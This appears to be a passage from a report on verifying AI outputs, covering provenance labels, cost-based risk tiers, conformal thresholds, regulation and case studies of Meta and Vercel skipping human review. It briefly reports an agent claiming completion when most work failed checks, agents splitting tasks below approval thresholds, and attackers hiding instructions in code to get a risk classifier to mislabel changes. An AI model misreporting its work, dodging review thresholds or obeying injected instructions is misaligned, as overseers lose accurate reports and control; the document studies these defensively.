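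| Shown with the statements | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its results | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Analysis steps, errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The red marks were always right, so the last row mainly shows that people believe an accurate checker. The group with the code is more useful for judging whether evidence helps, because nothing pointed them to the errors. They still rated the wrong statements far lower than people who saw no evidence did, so some of them probably found the mistakes themselves, although 16 of the 30 were beginner programmers or had never programmed. Law and colleagues recorded ratings, not detection rates, so an average near zero could mean that half the group spotted the errors or that everybody was unsure.

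A real checker will miss some errors. In Law and colleagues' prototype, claims that pass the check appear in blue, so a missed error would look approved. Their experiments did not include this case, though it matters most for errors that go undetected.

### What people infer from an AI label, or from its absence

Labelling content as AI-generated gives readers no evidence to check the content against. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, put such labels on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" lowered the ratings about three times as much.

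This kind of label therefore changes how much people trust what they read without helping them tell true from false. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to people's assumption that AI had written the headlines with no human supervision. That is a good reason to show the check status next to the origin, since a label such as "AI draft, figures checked against the ledger" corrects the assumption where it is wrong.

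Labels can also affect trust in unlabeled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 5,271 people and attached warnings to some false headlines. The warnings modestly lowered belief in those headlines, but people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than they did when no headline had a warning. Some readers apparently took a missing warning as a sign that the headline had passed a check.

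It is partly reasonable for readers to trust a claim more because it has no flag. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrong, and a checker examines half of them, finds eight of the ten errors there and flags them. The 92 claims without a flag contain 12 errors, so their error rate is 13% instead of 20%, which justifies trusting them a little more. But the 13% combines the 42 claims that passed the check, of which about 5% are wrong, with the 50 that nobody examined, of which 20% are wrong.

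Marking the checked claims solved the problem in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, and the unmarked headlines lost their undeserved advantage and even ended up at a slight disadvantage. This result supports labelling unchecked outputs "unchecked" instead of leaving the field empty.

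Readers tend to trust content less when evidence is missing, which is the opposite of what happens when a warning is missing. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants saw some answers with sources or explanations and some without, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. The effect of a missing label on trust therefore seems to depend on what readers think the label is for. An AI label works more like a warning, so readers who are used to seeing one may trust AI text too much when it has lost its label. Neither headline experiment tested this directly.

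### How reviewers treat pull requests marked as AI-written

Many programmers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. About 65% said they initially trust an AI-authored pull request less than a human-authored one, and 61% said they require more evidence for it. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one.

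Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that respondents were willing to review an AI-authored change if it had a limited scope, evidence beyond automatic tests and a person who would take responsibility for it after merging. Respondents were describing what they believe they do, and experiments on the AI-authorship label itself give conflicting results.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements and editing actions of 28 students who worked on faulty code from GitHub Copilot. Students who knew an AI had written the code were better at validating and repairing it. They also used search tools more often (4.6 times compared with 2.8), although that difference fell short of statistical significance. Their mental workload tended to be higher.

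The students who knew the code's origin also paid more attention to its comments. Those comments were the instructions given to Copilot, so they described what the code was supposed to do. The label may have helped because students then knew they had a specification to check the code against.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in a much larger experiment. The 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex.

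The results may conflict because the tasks differed. The students in Tang and colleagues' study had to repair faults, which rewards extra searching, while participants in Singh and colleagues' study only had to accept or reject a revision. The larger experiment is the better guide for ordinary code review, and its results suggest that making changes simpler would help reviewers find errors more than labelling the changes' author would.

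Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 AI-written pull requests on GitHub with 5,574 human-written ones from the same repositories. Humans took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to AI agents, such as an order to fix a failing test. Excluding these and other commands to software, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 AI-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones.

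By contrast, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes also received slightly more human comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies disagree on whether reviewers accept agents' pull requests more or less often than human ones, and that much of this work uses a single dataset, with different choices of agents and repositories. None of these comparisons isolates the label's effect, because AI-written changes also differ from human ones in size and purpose.

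Any effect the label has may wear off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers may stop noticing the label in a code base where nearly every change carries one. They would also learn very little from it, since they could assume AI authorship anyway.

### Which labels change what people check

In the two experiments that measured error detection with source links, links raised detection in Kim and colleagues' experiment but left it unchanged in the test of SymGen. The most likely reason is that people had different information to check answers against when they had no links. Kim and colleagues' participants had nothing else to use, and one wrote that without sources they had to go with their gut. The annotators who tested SymGen had the full table of statistics either way, so the links only saved them from searching through it.

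An organisation can use this difference to predict the effect of its own links. If reviewers already have the ledger or log open, links to it will probably save time and leave the number of escaped errors about the same. If reviewers currently judge outputs by how plausible they sound, links should help them find more errors, but each check will take longer. Either way, the evidence should open next to the claim, because most people won't go looking for it.

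Labels that name only the author have mostly changed attitudes. People trust the content less, or say they do, but the largest experiment on code review found no effect on reviewers' decisions. The main exception is Tang and colleagues' small experiment, which found an improvement. An author label therefore gives little reason to expect that fewer errors will get through, and an organisation should not count it as a check.

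## Sorting outputs into tiers by the cost of an error

Evidence next to a claim can make a check faster or more accurate, but somebody still has to decide which outputs to check. Risk tiers let an organisation decide this in advance. To set the boundaries between tiers, it has to compare the cost of a check with the losses the check prevents.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an output has a chance p of containing an error, and the error would cause a loss L if it took effect. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check costs c and has a detection rate d, so with a check the organisation pays c plus the expected loss from errors the check misses, p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

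c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

**p × d × L > c**

A six-minute check by someone who costs $60 an hour makes c $6. If 2% of outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, the check saves money when an error would cost more than $500. If reviewers catch only 13.6% (the section on asking people for approval explains this figure), it saves money only when an error would cost more than about $2,200. Outputs whose errors would cost between those two amounts would be worth checking if reviewers caught more errors, so a manager should try to improve a weak check before dropping it.

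The rule needs small corrections for the cost of fixing errors that checks catch and the cost of redoing correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. If each fix or redo costs $21 and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs, the break-even loss rises from $500 to about $607.

Automatic tests should come before human checks. If a nearly free test removes 30% of the errors, the error rate that reaches reviewers falls from 2% to 1.4%, and the break-even loss for the human check rises to about $714. That figure would rise further if the test removed the obvious errors and left the ones that reviewers also miss.

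The team in the earlier example receives 400 outputs a week, 5% of which are wrong, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Suppose an error costs $5,000 in 100 of the outputs and $50 in the other 300. At these rates, checking an output saves more on average than it costs if an error would cost more than $150. The table leaves out the cost of corrections.

| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Escaped errors | Loss from escaped errors | Total |
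|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything checked once | $2,400 | 4 | $5,150 | $7,550 |
| High-stakes outputs checked once | $600 | 16 | $5,750 | $6,350 |
| High-stakes outputs checked twice | $1,200 | 15.5 | $3,250 | $4,450 |

Dropping the low-stakes checks saves money but lets four times as many errors through and slightly increases the loss from errors. The loss falls only in the last row, where the team uses a third of the time it saved to have a second reviewer check the high-stakes outputs. In this example, the second reviewer catches half of the errors the first one missed. Tiers therefore reduce harm only if reviewers spend some of the freed time on high-stakes outputs. If a company cuts its reviewers' hours instead, more errors get through, though it may still save money overall.

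### What the rule leaves out

An average loss doesn't show whether a few rare errors are catastrophic. If one error in 10,000 costs $20 million and the rest cost nothing, L is $2,000, the same as if every error cost $2,000. A company that can absorb many $2,000 losses may not survive a $20 million one.

The chance of such an error is also very hard to establish. A sample of n outputs with no errors shows with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3/n, so 300 clean outputs show a rate below 1%. If any error in an action would cost $20 million, a $6 check that catches 60% of errors pays unless the error rate is below one in two million, and showing that would take about six million clean outputs. An organisation can't wait for this evidence, so it should either require a check on such actions, whatever their record, or forbid agents to take them.

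The rule also treats every output separately, although errors often share a cause. If 2% of 400 outputs contain unrelated errors that cost $100 each, the weekly loss is $800, so spending $2,400 to check them all isn't worthwhile. But a faulty model update might put the same wrong formula into all 400, at a cost of $40,000. If each check had an independent 60% chance of catching the fault, checking five outputs would cost $30 and find it about 99% of the time. Shared errors are the main reason to sample low tiers instead of ignoring them, and the section on measurement explains how.

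Finally, L has to include harm to people outside the organisation. When a benefits office wrongly refuses a payment, the office loses very little, but the applicant may be unable to pay the rent. An office that counted only its own losses would put refusals in its lowest tier. Even a correct total can hide unfairness, because the average loss can be low while most of the errors fall on the same small group.

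### Judging the stakes

Few organisations can put a figure on L for every kind of output. Four criteria give a rough estimate:

- **Severity:** how badly one error would hurt one person or account.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the error, and at what cost.
- **Reach:** how many people, records or later decisions the error would affect.
- **Time until discovery:** how long the error would do harm before somebody noticed.

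The last criterion, how long an error goes unnoticed, is easy to forget. A wrong price that loses a shop $40 a day costs $40 if a customer complains the same day, but $14,600 if nobody notices it until an audit a year later.

*Article 7* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has a longer list for a similar purpose. It sets out the criteria the European Commission must weigh before adding a new use to the Act's high-risk list. These include the intensity of the harm, its ability to affect many people, whether a human can override the system, whether those affected can opt out, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. They do not include the time until an error is discovered. The rule that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible is worth borrowing. If a hospital wrongly refuses a treatment and approves it a month later,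 the patient has still gone a month without it.

The criteria then have to be combined into a single tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", the scale of the potential harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. Averaging the scores could hide a serious risk, because an agent that scores 3 for taking irreversible actions and 1 on the other eleven dimensions averages only 1.17.

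Liu and colleagues also use an average to separate the low tier from the medium one, but in the published formula it never changes the result. The average can't reach the cut-off of 1.5 unless some dimension scores at least 2, and one score of 2 already makes the agent medium-risk. Apart from an adjustment for autonomy, an agent's highest score determines its tier.

Assigning each agent a tier by the highest of its twelve scores can put most agents in the top tier. Long-term memory alone scores a 3, which is enough to put a harmless assistant that remembers its user's preferences in that tier. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would be in the top tier. Real scores tend to rise together, which would lower that figure, but a top tier that contains most of the work saves very little checking. It is better to take the highest score over a few criteria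 that measure harm directly, such as the four above.

### Four tiers for a water company

The following scheme is for a hypothetical water company whose staff use AI agents for paperwork, billing and operations. Each output belongs in the highest tier whose description it matches, even in part.

| Tier | What an error would do | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waste a colleague's time, and come to light within days | Meeting notes, first drafts, searches of the repair log | None routinely; a person checks a random sample |
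| 2 | Cost up to $500 and be easy to undo | Changes of address, sorting of customer emails | An automatic test compares the output with its source, and a person sees the failures and a random sample |
| 3 | Cost more than $500, affect many customers, or stay hidden for months | Large refunds, tariff codes, published reports | A named person compares it with the evidence before it takes effect |
| 4 | Endanger health, cut off someone's water, or be impossible to undo | Chlorine dosing, disconnections, deletion of records | Two people check it independently, or the agent may not do it |

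The $500 boundary is the break-even loss from the first example, and the company should recalculate it with its own figures. Tariff codes are in tier 3 because one wrong code can affect many households. An overcharge of $2 a month across 30,000 households would add up to $720,000 by the next annual audit.

In tier 4, two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they missed errors independently. They will do worse if the second reviewer can see that the first approved the output, or if both rely on the same misleading evidence.

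### Ways to assign a tier

Fixed rules are the simplest way to assign tiers. Software sets the tier based on the kind of action, the amount of money or the destination of the data. People can predict and audit the result, but the rules are crude, and anyone who knows a threshold can stay just below it. The agent shouldn't choose its own tier, for the same reason that it shouldn't edit the label that records whether its work passed a check.

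Rules for agents last longer if they refer to capabilities instead of particular tools. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose this in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and a Singapore university. Their capabilities include making payments, running code and publishing official statements without human oversight. Rules written for each tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date, because many search tools do the same job, while a single GitHub connection can let an agent both read pull requests and commit code.

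A risk model is a statistical model that predicts how likely an output is to contain an error or cause a failure, based on features such as its length, subject or author. It can find patterns that nobody would have written into a rule. But it learns from errors that people noticed, so if nobody checks the low tier, it gets no examples of errors there and will keep rating such work as safe. The next section covers results from Meta, Vercel and breast screening, where low-risk work skipped full human review.

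The source's track record can also help determine an output's tier. Provenance labels let an organisation count how often each version of an AI system has been wrong on each kind of task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action. A good record in one class does not justify more authority in another, and some actions always require approval. An agent's record of handling 300 address changes without an error is therefore not evidence that it can handle refunds. A new model version should start a new record, since its errors may be different.

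Rules about amounts and destinations mostly estimate the cost of an error (L), while track records, most risk models and the AI system's own confidence estimate its probability (p). A chlorine dose still needs a check even if the AI system is 99.9% sure of it. Fixed rules can set the minimum tier, and estimates of p can help decide which outputs within a tier get extra attention.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

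In selective prediction, an AI system gives each output a confidence score, accepts those above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character-recognition machines in the 1950s. Its performance is measured by coverage, the share of outputs the system accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those accepted outputs.

Under the break-even rule, a person should review an output when its chance of error exceeds c / (d × L), where c is the cost of the check, d is the share of errors it catches and L is the loss from an uncaught error. For a $6 check that catches 60% of errors, the threshold is 1% if the loss would be $1,000 and 0.1% if it would be $10,000.

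Suppose the team with 400 outputs accepts the 300 with the highest scores and reviews the other 100, and only three of the 20 errors are among the accepted outputs. Reviewers catch 80% of the other 17, so about six errors escape in total. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, 15 errors would be among the accepted outputs and 16 would escape. Reviewing all 400 outputs would let four errors escape but take 40 hours instead of ten.

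The benefit depends on whether wrong outputs get lower scores. A model's stated confidence can be uninformative, and an agent's report that it has finished a task may carry no information about whether the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes tests of four models on 50 coding tasks, in which one model submitted work in every trial but only 44% of its trials passed an external check. Asking a system the same question several times and comparing the answers often gives a better signal. Neither method will catch a mistake that the system makes consistently, such as a misconception learned in training.

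Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses the threshold so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit. The team first collects n past outputs and finds out which of them were wrong. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong outputs that would have skipped review. It then picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong outputs that skip review + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

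where α is the largest share of errors it will tolerate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next output is wrong. In return, the chance that a new output is both wrong and skips review is at most α.

With α at 1% and 999 past outputs, the team may lower the threshold as long as no more than nine wrong outputs would have skipped review. With 99 past outputs, none may skip it. With fewer than 99, no threshold meets the condition, so a person has to review every output.

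The limit applies to all outputs together. If 60% of them skip review, a 1% limit allows about 1.7% of the unreviewed outputs to be wrong, or up to 10% if only 10% skip review. The limit is also an average, so errors can concentrate in one group. Suppose 5% of a company's invoices come from foreign suppliers, and 15% of these are wrong and skip review. The company can still meet its 1% limit if less than about 0.26% of its other invoices are wrong and skip review.

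The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new output could just as well have been one of the past outputs in the sample. This assumption fails when the model version changes, when a new kind of customer appears, or when a fraudster learns which invoices the system accepts with high confidence. The method also assumes that the team's record of past errors is correct. If the people who prepared the sample missed a random 40% of the errors, a limit of 1% actually allows about 1.7%.

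A more general version limits the average loss instead of the error rate. It requires a maximum possible loss, B, and adds B / (n + 1) to the estimate as a safety margin, where n is the number of past outputs. With a maximum of $20 million and 999 past outputs, this adds $20,000 per output, so the method cannot justify skipping a check where a catastrophe is possible. It works best for frequent decisions with moderate, bounded losses, such as matching invoices to orders.

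### Official tiers in late 2026

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and high-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. *Article 6* classes a system as high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. A system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, hiring and water supply. An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption.

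The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law signed on 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex) moved their start dates from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly delayed the Act's demands on high-risk systems and that these demands remain excessive.

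Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. A general-purpose system with no consistent limits on its use would also count as high-risk.

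A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, classes federal agencies' AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for such uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. The memorandum does not cover private companies unless they supply the government.

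Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance on AI agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess an agent's risk before deploying it, including whether it can change data or only read it and whether its actions are reversible. They should also require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. Of the three schemes, this one comes closest to sorting individual actions.

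The European and American classes apply to whole systems or uses, while most of the verification burden comes from checking individual outputs. If the water company used AI as a safety component in running its network, the system would be high-risk under Annex III. The Act would require human oversight of it, but would not specify which of a thousand daily valve settings a person should check. The Act requires a check on individual outputs in one case, remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Conversely, an AI office assistant outside every legal class can still draft the letter that wrongly threatens a family with disconnection. An organisation should treat the legal class as a minimum and sort the outputs itself.

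### How tiers fail

A low-tier output can end up in a high-stakes decision. At the water company, an AI summary of a phone call is in tier 1 until somebody uses it to decide whether to disconnect the caller. The stakes of an item depend on everything people do with it:

**stakes(item) ≥ the highest of stakes(use 1), stakes(use 2), …, stakes(use n)**

This rule works in the opposite direction to the one for trust, which an output inherits from its weakest source. Liu and colleagues apply the same principle to groups of agents, which take the tier of their riskiest member. But applying it strictly would push most outputs into the top tier, because nearly any note might someday matter to an important decision. It takes less work to leave the summary in tier 1, labeled "unchecked", and, when someone uses it for a decision, check the one or two facts that decision depends on.

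The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks has the same weakness, since preparation can determine the result. A system that only summarises job applications can still get a candidate rejected by leaving out a qualification. The draft guidelines address part of the problem. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemptions would not cover a component of a larger system, including an agentic one, if the components' joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

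People can also split work to keep it in a low tier. If only refunds above $500 need approval, someone can issue eleven refunds of $490, totaling $5,390, without any approval. An AI agent may do this without intending to avoid review, because it breaks large tasks into small steps. Software should add up related actions by customer, task and time period before it assigns a tier. EU regulators face the same problem with whole systems. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the EU's draft guidelines, several AI systems would count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says this closes off "artificial segmentation".

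Splitting a change can help, because reviewers find errors more easily in small, simple code changes than in complex ones. The organisation can give the whole set one tier, based on its combined effect, and still let people review the changes one at a time.

Tiers also go out of date. If a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, the break-even loss for a $6 check rises from $500 to $2,000. If reviewers then grow less alert and catch 30% of errors instead of 60%, it rises to $4,000. The stakes can rise at the same time, for example when a report that five colleagues used to read starts to feed an automatic billing system. The AI Act provides for a yearly review of the Annex III list, and the European Commission can add, change or remove uses between reviews, but a company's agents change faster than that. Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities,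 tools or setting change. A serious error in a low tier should also trigger one.

When reviewers have a backlog, the quickest way to clear it is to move work to a lower tier, so tiers can end up reflecting how much time reviewers had rather than the cost of an error. Anyone who proposes such a move should have to show, from a recent sample of checked outputs, that the error rate or the likely loss has fallen.

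## Results where low-risk work skipped full human review

Meta and Vercel, a web-hosting company, have let low-risk code changes go live without a human reviewer. A breast-screening programme in Sweden has had one radiologist read most scans instead of two. All three counted errors afterwards, so their results help show whether risk tiers let more errors through. Meta has also tested spending more review on the riskiest work.

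### How Meta merges changes without a reviewer

In one year, the number of code changes per developer at Meta grew by 51%, and changes written by people roughly doubled in length. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth, and reviewers fell behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR that approves and merges low-risk changes and leaves the rest to people.

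A change goes through five stages, and if it fails any of them, it needs a human reviewer:

1. RADAR identifies whether a person or a program wrote the change, and which program.
2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code under financial-reporting controls, and changes that need an additional reviewer anyway.
3. The Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model, estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. The change must rank among the safest, with a cut-off that depends on its source.
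4. A language model reads the code and looks for safe edits, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security holes. It approves the change only if it finds no warning sign and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
5. Automatic checks must pass before the change merges. If a program wrote the change, there is also a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

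The cut-offs differ widely:

| What wrote the change | Risk score needed | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| A program that applies a fixed rule | None | No |
| An AI agent on a task with a strong safety record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other AI agents | Safest 20% | Yes |
| A person | Safest 5% | Yes |

Programs with fixed rules skip both checks because somebody has already approved the program. Most of the AI agents' work comes from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and engineers rarely rejected or reverted them. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the damage a faulty one can do before somebody notices.

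People face the strictest cut-off, probably because a runbook repeats the same narrow job and builds up a track record, while an engineer's next change could be of any kind. Teams can also set their own cut-offs. One large part of the company has relaxed its cut-off so far that the risk score no longer stops changes written by programs, which leaves the decision to the AI reviewer.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Their median review time was also 35% shorter than that of changes reviewed by people.

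### Why RADAR's low incident rate doesn't show that skipping review is safe

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they would have a low incident rate even if people reviewed every one. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) indicates how large this effect could be. It reports tests of early versions of the Diff Risk Score on past changes at Meta, made when human review was standard. The half of changes that one model rated riskier had caused 84.6% of severe incidents, so the safer half's rate of severe incidents was less than a fifth of the riskier half's, although both had gone through the same review process. With the best language model in the study, it was about an eighth.

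RADAR filters much more heavily than that. It also rejects changes in which the AI reviewer finds any warning sign, and runbooks that recently caused an incident. This filtering alone could plausibly explain the fiftyfold difference. It would also explain why reverts fell only to a third, since the risk score mainly predicts incidents and engineers revert changes for many other reasons.

The published ratio of one fiftieth does not show whether skipping human review increased incidents. If other changes cause 50 incidents per 100,000 and RADAR's changes cause one, the ratio is one fiftieth even if human reviewers would have prevented half of RADAR's incidents. To measure the effect of skipping review, Meta would have to send a random sample of qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the sample's incident rate with that of the other qualifying changes. Adams and colleagues did not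 do this, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the groups may have influenced the results.

An ambiguously worded footnote comes closest to answering the question. Experts examined every incident, and the footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That would be good evidence that review would have added little. But the experts already knew what had gone wrong, Adams and colleagues don't explain how the experts reached their judgment, and the footnote doesn't cover reverts.

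The published ratios also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 it did not merge. If every revert and incident came from changes it merged, those changes would have about 54% of the revert rate of other changes, instead of 33%, and about one thirtieth of their incident rate.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the cut-off did not make the system less safe, but they report reverts and incidents only for the whole period, so readers can't compare the rates before and after it was relaxed.

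A low-risk group can also contain a substantial share of the incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested a similar model on past changes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, which stops all deployments during major live events. About 5% of those changes caused incidents. The model identified 78.8% of the risky changes and missed the other 21.2%. Of the changes it flagged, 92.6% were risky.

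If those figures held for 1,000 new changes, the model would flag about 43 and clear 957. About 11 of the cleared changes would cause incidents, whereas a complete freeze would prevent all 50 incidents. An incident rate of about 1% among cleared changes may be acceptable on an ordinary day but not during a live final. Prime Video still had to test the model during live events without using its output to make decisions.

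### Extra review for Meta's riskiest changes

Meta first used the Diff Risk Score to decide which code changes could go ahead during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when companies stop most changes to avoid failures. Meta reports that during one partner event in 2024, it merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked. It says these had "minimal production impact" but doesn't give the number of incidents.

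The company later used the score to add review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week randomised trial on the riskiest 5% of changes. Of 15,794 changes, 7,981 went through ordinary review. For the other 7,813, software assigned an additional reviewer who knew the relevant code. If a change was still high-risk and had no approval from a recommended reviewer when its author tried to merge it, the author saw a warning and could override it by giving a reason.

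| Measure | Change with the extra reviewer and warning |
|---|---|
| Final version below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| Time reviewers actively spent on the change | +0.97% |
| Time from publishing the change to closing it | +0.45% |

These increases are relative, so if 20% of changes ended below the threshold after ordinary review, about 21.9% did with the extra steps. Paraspatki and colleagues don't publish the actual shares. It is also unclear whether the additional abandoned changes were faulty ones that authors were right to drop or useful work that had become too much trouble.

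Active reviewing time rose by only 1%, far less than one would expect if a second person had read each change carefully. Many of the assigned reviewers may have barely looked at the change, or may have replaced someone who would otherwise have read it.

The trial's main weakness is that it measured risk with the same score that triggered the warning, instead of counting incidents. Code authors had a reason to lower the score, because a change below the threshold no longer needed the additional approval. Many probably did so by making the code safer. But the model's score also depends on the title, summary and test plan, so an author could in principle lower it by describing the same code differently. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score may not mean fewer incidents.

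A second experiment casts some doubt on how much the additional reviewer contributed. Over two weeks, it covered 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. All had the warning and an additional reviewer, but for about half, a new model chose reviewers with more recent experience of the code and its author. Those reviewers left 9.94% more comments, and total active reviewing time rose by 10.79%, but the share of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not change significantly. The warning may have produced most of the effect in the first trial, or the second trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

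Even a perfect review of the riskiest 5% of changes would miss most incidents. In Abreu and colleagues' tests on past data, that group accounted for 18.7% of severe incidents with the simpler model and about 26% with the best language model. Adams and colleagues describe a later version that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, leaving 40% in the other tiers.

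### Vercel's unreviewed pull requests

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that compared reviewed and unreviewed changes in the same risk tier. The company's largest code repository, which contains its website, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, receives over 400 pull requests a week. Previously, every pull request needed a person's approval, and merging took 29 hours on average. More than half of the approvals came without a comment.

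Vercel had a language model label each pull request as high or low risk. High risk includes changes to authentication, payments, security and infrastructure. Low risk includes styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off. The model must quote evidence from the code before choosing a label, so that it bases its decision on the code and not on the title. Regardless of the model's label, a pull request that changes 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code need human review.

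Vercel introduced the risk labels in stages. For about three weeks, the model only classified pull requests while staff compared its labels with their own judgement and improved its instructions. Engineers then saw the labels and could report mistakes. Finally, Vercel stopped requiring human approval for low-risk pull requests, although authors could still ask for it. The company had decided in advance to stop if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate or if engineers came to oppose the system. The limit for reverts was 5.1%, which is lenient for low-risk work. At that rate, engineers would have reverted 34 of the 671 pull requests that skipped review.

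None of the low-risk pull requests that skipped full human review were reverted. Of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people did review, two (0.39%) were reverted. Average merge time across the repository fell to 10.9 hours.

These results are encouraging but don't show that review made no difference. If reviewed and unreviewed changes were equally likely to need reverting, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate without review could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.39% in the reviewed group. The section on measurement explains how to calculate such limits when no errors have appeared.

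The groups may also have differed from the start, because people chose which low-risk pull requests to review and may have picked the harder ones. 70% of those reviews produced no comments, so the experiment mostly compared no review with very light review. Vercel takes this as evidence that mandatory review was "theater". The figures fit that view, but they are little evidence of what a careful review would have caught.

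Counting reverts misses less serious faults, as in He and colleagues' study. Reviewers asked for corrections on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would have asked for corrections on about six of the 671 that nobody reviewed. By the break-even rule, if 0.4% of changes are faulty, a $6 check that catches 60% of faults is worthwhile only when a fault would cost more than $2,500, which few styling errors would.

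The classifier's errors could do more harm. It labels 92% of security-related pull requests and 93% of those affecting data integrity as high-risk, so the other 7–8% are labelled low-risk and can merge without review unless a fixed rule stops them. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in the code. Vercel removes invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, and tests three kinds of attack whenever it updates the system. The main danger is that a successful attack would get a high-risk change labelled low-risk, although Vercel describes the worst case as one low-risk pull request getting automatic approval.

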